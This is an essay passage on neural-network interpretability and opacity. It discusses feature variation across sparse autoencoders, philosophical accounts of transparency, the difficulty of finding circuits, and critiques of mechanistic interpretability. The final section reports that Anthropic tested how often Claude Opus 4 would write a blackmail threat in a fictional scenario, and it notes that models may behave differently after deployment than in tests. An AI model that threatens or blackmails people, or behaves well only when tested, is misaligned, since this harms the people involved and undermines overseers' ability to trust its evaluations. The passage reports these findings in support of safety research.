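The results weaken one popular argument for features, which is that autoencoders find directions with sensible descriptions, because autoencoders find such directions in random networks too. Experiments in which researchers predicted the effect of a change and then made it are better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude and got "Sacramento", after grouping several similar features by hand. A larger dictionary might have split "Texas" into more features, and a different seed might have split it in other ways, but neither would change the result of that swap. The experiment does not show that the model has exactly one Texas feature, or that the group had exactly the right members.

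This evidence gives some support to the most radical criticism, that there is no fact about which features a network has. In the regions where autoencoders find different axes from run to run, there may be no correct set of axes, or later layers may use particular directions that autoencoders are too crude to find. Nobody has shown which. But the same experiments also found thousands of features that appeared in nearly every run and mattered to GPT-2's predictions, and most of those disappeared when the weights were random. These results are hard to explain if features exist only in the researcher's interpretation.

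This evidence most weakens the hope of listing every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers wanted such a list so that they could check, for instance, that the model would never lie. That check requires knowing that the list is complete. If a third of the features in one autoencoder appear in none of eight others, a researcher who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder can't conclude that the model has none.

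## Why a fully visible network can still be hard to understand

The black-box metaphor also suggests that we would understand a network if we could see inside it. *Seeing without knowing*, an article about holding algorithms to account, notes that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works, and questions whether opening a black box would ever be enough. Neural networks are a good test because anyone who has the weights can see everything in the network. That was enough to understand networks A and B, the two small networks that give the same answers to on-off inputs by different methods. It is not enough to understand a large language model, and there are several competing explanations for why.

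### Opaque to whom

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. He calls it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. People can differ over which elements are relevant. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

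Opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the system. Network A is opaque to someone who has never seen its formulas, but ten minutes of studying them can make it clear. A large language model is currently opaque even to the people who built it. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to us, because they are so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand them.

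The physicist Steven Weinberg gave the example of a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would print a huge quantity of numbers, and a reader would have no obvious way to find the water's temperature or turbulence in them. The record would be complete, but the reader would need concepts that it does not contain. Physicists already had the concept of temperature, whereas someone reading a network's activations may need a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

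According to Facchini and Termine, most technical researchers implicitly regard opacity as a property of the system, a by-product of its complexity, rather than as a relation between the system and the people studying it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of those people. The number of weights is a fact about the network, but how much of a problem it causes depends on what the reader can do, just as a shelf can be out of reach for one person and not for another. The relational definition is useful in practice because it makes clear that better tools and training can reduce opacity without changing the network.

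### Three kinds of transparency

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system, and a person can have one without another. Andrea Vedaldi's hypothetical example shows how they differ. A hospital has a network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, along with all its weights, and the network gives a high risk to a woman whose scan looks healthy.

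Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, here the rule that turns a scan into a risk. The rule might raise the risk if a certain fine texture is denser in one breast than in the other. Structural transparency means knowing how the program carries out that rule, including which units detect the texture and which compare the two sides. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with the actual machine and data, such as whether a scanner fault left a streak on this woman's image that the network detected as the texture.

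Creel argues that each kind can exist without the others. For example, a radiologist could know the rule but nothing about the units, and a technician could discover the streak without knowing the rule.

The hospital's engineers have access to every number, so they could follow the scan through the network unit by unit. Creel describes a nearly identical case, in which an observer of a smaller network can trace thousands of units' responses to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. The observer still would not know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each unit contributed. We lack functional transparency because we don't know the procedure the network learned, even though we know the procedure used to train it.

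In an earlier book, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine every step. Creel objects that speed is not the real problem, since even a simple calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch but is easy to understand afterwards. Following one input to its output is not enough either, because that path might be unusually easy, such as one that leads straight to an error message. To predict what the whole program will do, we need to know how its parts work together. A diagram of the parts can show this for ordinary software, but a diagram of a deep network would show a vast number of simple units and would not help much.

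Programs written by people can also be hard to understand even when all their code is visible. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. In climate models, programmers add local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory, and these accumulate until nobody can say exactly which algorithm the program follows. But a climate model usually starts from equations that someone chose, so it is easier to begin understanding than a neural network.

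### What the network learned

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge drew a different distinction, between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. The first means not knowing how training changes the network's weights in response to the data, and the second means not knowing which patterns in the data it relies on. Radiologists could have a complete theory of training and still not know which sign in the tissue predicts cancer for the mammogram network. They could also identify the sign by experiment without knowing how training works.

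Boge supports the distinction with an experiment by Chang and colleagues, who trained networks to recognize simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. To find out what the networks were using, they weighted the collisions so that every value of the particle's mass was equally common, and the mass therefore carried no information about which collisions involved the particle. The network could then no longer recognize one version of the particle, but with another version it still did better than guessing until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerged. The physicists learned what the networks relied on without examining how the networks' weights had changed.

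This worked because the physicists had made the data themselves and knew which quantities to try. Boge worries about genuine discoveries, where nobody knows what to try. If a network found traces of an unexpected particle, physicists might have less to go on than they did when the muon turned up in the twentieth century, because they would not know which features of the data the network had used to detect it.

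### A trillion weights

The largest networks have so many weights that nobody could read them all. At one weight per second, without sleep, reading a trillion would take

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 31,700 years.

Doing the network's arithmetic by hand would take even longer. If the network uses every weight once for each word it produces, each word requires about a trillion multiplications and a trillion additions. A person doing one operation per second would need about 63,000 years to work out a single word.

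Lack of time is only part of the problem. A million people could read all the weights in less than twelve days if each read a million of them. But even if everyone reported their numbers accurately, the combined reports would only copy the network without explaining how it works.

A million people could share the work of reading an encyclopedia and learn a great deal, because each article makes sense by itself, but a single weight in a neural network does not. In network A, knowing that the weight from h2 to the output is −2 is of little use until we know that h2 measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1. Programmers avoid this problem by dividing their code into functions with stated tasks, so that a colleague can use a function without reading its code. Training does not label the parts it produces, and it may not produce parts that people can study separately.

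### Searching for a small circuit

Researchers could avoid reading the whole network if they knew which small part of it to read. Many hope that networks carry out their abilities through small circuits, an idea that *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats as a hypothesis. Even if it is true, researchers still have to find the circuits. Each part can be in or out of a circuit, so a network with n parts has 2ⁿ possible circuits. For 300 parts, that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

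A search through many candidates can still be quick if there is a shortcut. Alphabetical order, for example, lets us find a name in a long list without reading every entry. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether a comparable shortcut exists for finding circuits. They proved that for many versions of this search in plain layered networks, such as A and B, no method can be both fast and right on every network. Here "fast" means that the time does not explode as the network grows. The proof assumes that P does not equal NP, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved.

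In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported that such a search stays hard even if researchers have overcome every other obstacle, and that approximation does not remove the difficulty. Full access to the weights therefore does not solve the problem.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example of how a search can go wrong. A network with two on-off inputs has six parts:

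| Part | When it is on |
|---|---|
| v1 | when x2 is on |
| v2 | when x1 is on |
| v3 | when x1 is on |
| v4 | when exactly one input is on |
| v5 | when exactly one input is on |
| v6 | never |

The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are on. It always equals x2, because v2 and v3 cancel each other, as do v4 and v5, and v6 does nothing.

Suppose a researcher removes parts one at a time, keeping the output correct, and reaches the circuit v1, v2, v3. Removing any single part now gives wrong answers, so she might stop there, even though she could remove v2 and v3 together and v1 alone would still give the correct output. If she had reached v2 and v4 instead, she could not have removed either part or both, yet she would still have had twice as many parts as necessary. She would also have had a different explanation of the same output, a problem that becomes much worse in larger networks.

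Researchers can make the search easier by accepting a less strict kind of circuit. Adolfi and colleagues defined a quasi-minimal circuit as one that does the task and contains at least one part it needs to do so. To find one, researchers line up the parts in any order and test the first half alone. If that half still does the task, they try a smaller group from the start of the line; if not, they try a larger one. Each test halves the stretch in which a necessary part must lie, so a network with a million parts needs only about 20 tests. The resulting circuit may include many useless parts. In the toy network, the circuit v1 to v5 is quasi-minimal.

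Every search also needs a way to decide whether a circuit does the task. Researchers usually compare the circuit with the network on a sample of inputs, which can mislead them for the same reason that on-off tests cannot tell network A from network B. Hadad and colleagues instead used software that can prove a circuit's output stays close to the network's across a continuous range of inputs. On image classifiers, they found that tiny changes to the inputs could break circuits chosen by sampling.

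The proofs by Adolfi and colleagues show that some networks are hard to search in the worst case, but they do not establish whether trained networks are among them. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also hard in the worst case, yet software has done it for lists of many thousands. Training may leave patterns that make circuits easier to find, as it did when OpenAI trained models with very few connections, but ordinary language models may still be typical hard cases. Researchers also may not need the smallest circuit if a somewhat larger one explains what they want to know.

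### Whether a short explanation can be faithful

Even after researchers find a circuit, it may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that we should expect this. Interpretability researchers want a description of a model that is detailed enough to be accurate and short enough for a person to work with. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph description would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model.

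If such a paragraph captured what the model does, they argue, it should be possible to build a vastly smaller model that works as well. Nobody has done this, which suggests that the complexity is necessary. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem "would have been a solved problem ages ago".

A shorter description of a network has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it will leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Those cases are often the dangerous ones. For example, "it follows the road" would have correctly described Dean Pomerleau's driving network at first, but the description would have failed when the car reached the bridge.

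The argument is convincing against attempts to describe an entire language model in a paragraph, but weaker against explanations of particular behavior. A telephone directory for a large city cannot be cut to a paragraph without losing most of the numbers, but one sentence can explain how it works. Much of a language model's size may likewise come from the number of facts and words it has to handle, so its methods could be simpler than its contents, though nobody knows how far this is true.

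One example fits their reasoning but counts against their conclusion. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small network adds numbers on a 113-hour clock, and the explanation takes about a paragraph. A programmer could indeed replace that network with a single line of code. But the short explanation was correct even though the network was much more complicated than the task required.

Short explanations can also reveal rare failures. OpenAI's account of how a small model closes brackets left out most of the network, but it correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists.

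Some evidence also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the units they had identified did less well, so other parts of the model must have been involved. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers said they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That conclusion was already harsh, and it is harder to defend now that researchers can replace "spider" with "ant" inside a commercial model and change its answer from eight legs to six.

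Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside networks. They favor representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or weakens them without tracing the underlying circuits. They compare this to meteorology, where forecasters study pressure and wind instead of individual molecules.

Williams and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers can reasonably reject the charge of reductionism. Biologists look for mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. On this view, an explanation of "Austin" in terms of "Texas" and "capital" is mechanistic even though it mentions no neurons. This argument removes much of the contrast between the two approaches, but it does not address rare cases, which any simplified description might miss.

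*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already made the more ambitious claim that people can fully interpret neural networks, and even reverse-engineer them, though this will take about as much effort as interpreting biological ones. The paper acknowledges that most progress had been on small or toy models, while the leading models were growing much faster. The reason for its optimism is that experiments on artificial networks are quick and cheap and can measure every activation exactly.

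Good experiments make the explanation of a network easier to find, but they don't make it shorter. If interpreting a network is like interpreting a brain, the full explanation might fill a library. Specialists could each know a section of it, as biologists do, and together they might predict the network's behavior well. By Humphreys's definition, the network would still be opaque to each of them, because none would know the whole explanation.

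### Whether people need to understand the network

In *Against Interpretability* (2019), Maya Krishnan denies that there is a well-defined black-box problem. She argues that words such as "interpretable" and "explainable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technique has made an algorithm interpretable or explainable. People who ask for an interpretation usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that it did not discriminate, and there may be other ways to provide that. To check whether a bank's network treats women unfairly, for instance, a regulator could compare its decisions on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

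Krishnan is right that the vocabulary is vague, and asking what an explanation is for often helps. But some questions about the inside of a network are precise. We can ask whether network A will give 1 or 0 for the input (0.5, 0.5), and calculate the answer from its formulas. Direct tests also require someone to know what to test for. A regulator knows that banks might discriminate by sex, but Pomerleau had no reason to check what his network would do without grass.

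In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan accepts that deep networks are opaque. She argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world with them is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain, rather than the networks' complexity.

She first considers a simpler case than deep networks, a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, repeating this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, although every coin would have stayed put with only 30% of its neighbors like it.

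Schelling's model is easy to understand, but understanding it is not enough to explain why real cities are segregated. The cause might have been discrimination by institutions, and in 1971 there was no evidence that households' own preferences played the part that Schelling's rule gave them. Later research provided some evidence, and the model then helped to explain segregation, although it was no simpler than before. Sullivan adds that people can learn from a model without knowing how a computer carries it out. Our understanding of segregation does not depend on whether the pieces are coins on a board or numbers in a program, or on which programming language someone used.

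In the mammogram case, doctors who had traced every unit of the network would still not know why a certain texture comes before cancer. To find out, they would need tissue samples and years of follow-up. They could learn something about the disease from good evidence about the texture, even if they knew little about the network.

Boge thinks Sullivan's account does not go far enough. Schelling chose his own variables, so researchers knew what to look for in real cities. But doctors do not know which link to test until they find out what the network has learned. For example, they can collect evidence about a texture only after they find out that the network uses it.

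Sullivan herself allows that opacity inside a model can matter. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), she argues that people need to know more about a model's inferences when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. For example, they need to know more about how a network decides who gets a biopsy than about how one recommends films.

Her main argument concerns what we can learn about the world from a network. Safety researchers mostly want to learn about the network itself. For them, the network is the thing to be explained, like the segregated city, and their explanations are the models. Link uncertainty is a problem for these models too. A circuit diagram may be as easy to follow as Schelling's checkerboard and still be wrong about the network. This is why Anthropic's researchers, after building an easier-to-read imitation of Claude, tested the imitation's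 "Texas" features on Claude itself.

### Testing a network that its builders can read

Anthropic can read every weight in its own models. Yet when it wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4 would write a blackmail threat in a test set at a fictional company, it ran the test many times.

A company that can inspect every weight in its model may still have to study it by comparing inputs with outputs, much as wartime engineers studied a sealed amplifier. In this practical sense, a model can be a black box even to its owner.

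Engineers can understand a system well and still need to test it. Aircraft makers, who understand their planes far better than anyone understands a language model, calculate in advance how a wing will behave and then check the calculation with a test flight. Developers of language models have no established way to calculate from the weights how often a model will make such a threat, so they have to run the model and count the threats.

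Access to a model's internals can still make behavioral tests more useful. Developers can restart a model from the moment before it wrote a threat, change some of its activations and see whether it writes one again. Williams and colleagues argue that studying behavior is part of the search for mechanisms. Biologists usually begin with something an organism does and then ask what produces it. Interpretability researchers can likewise start from a failed safety test and map the situations in which the model fails. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways, so the pattern of failures can help show which one the model uses.

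A passed test is harder to interpret, because a model may stay within its limits in every test for a reason that no longer applies once people start using it. Pomerleau's network, for example, stayed on the road as long as there was grass beside it.
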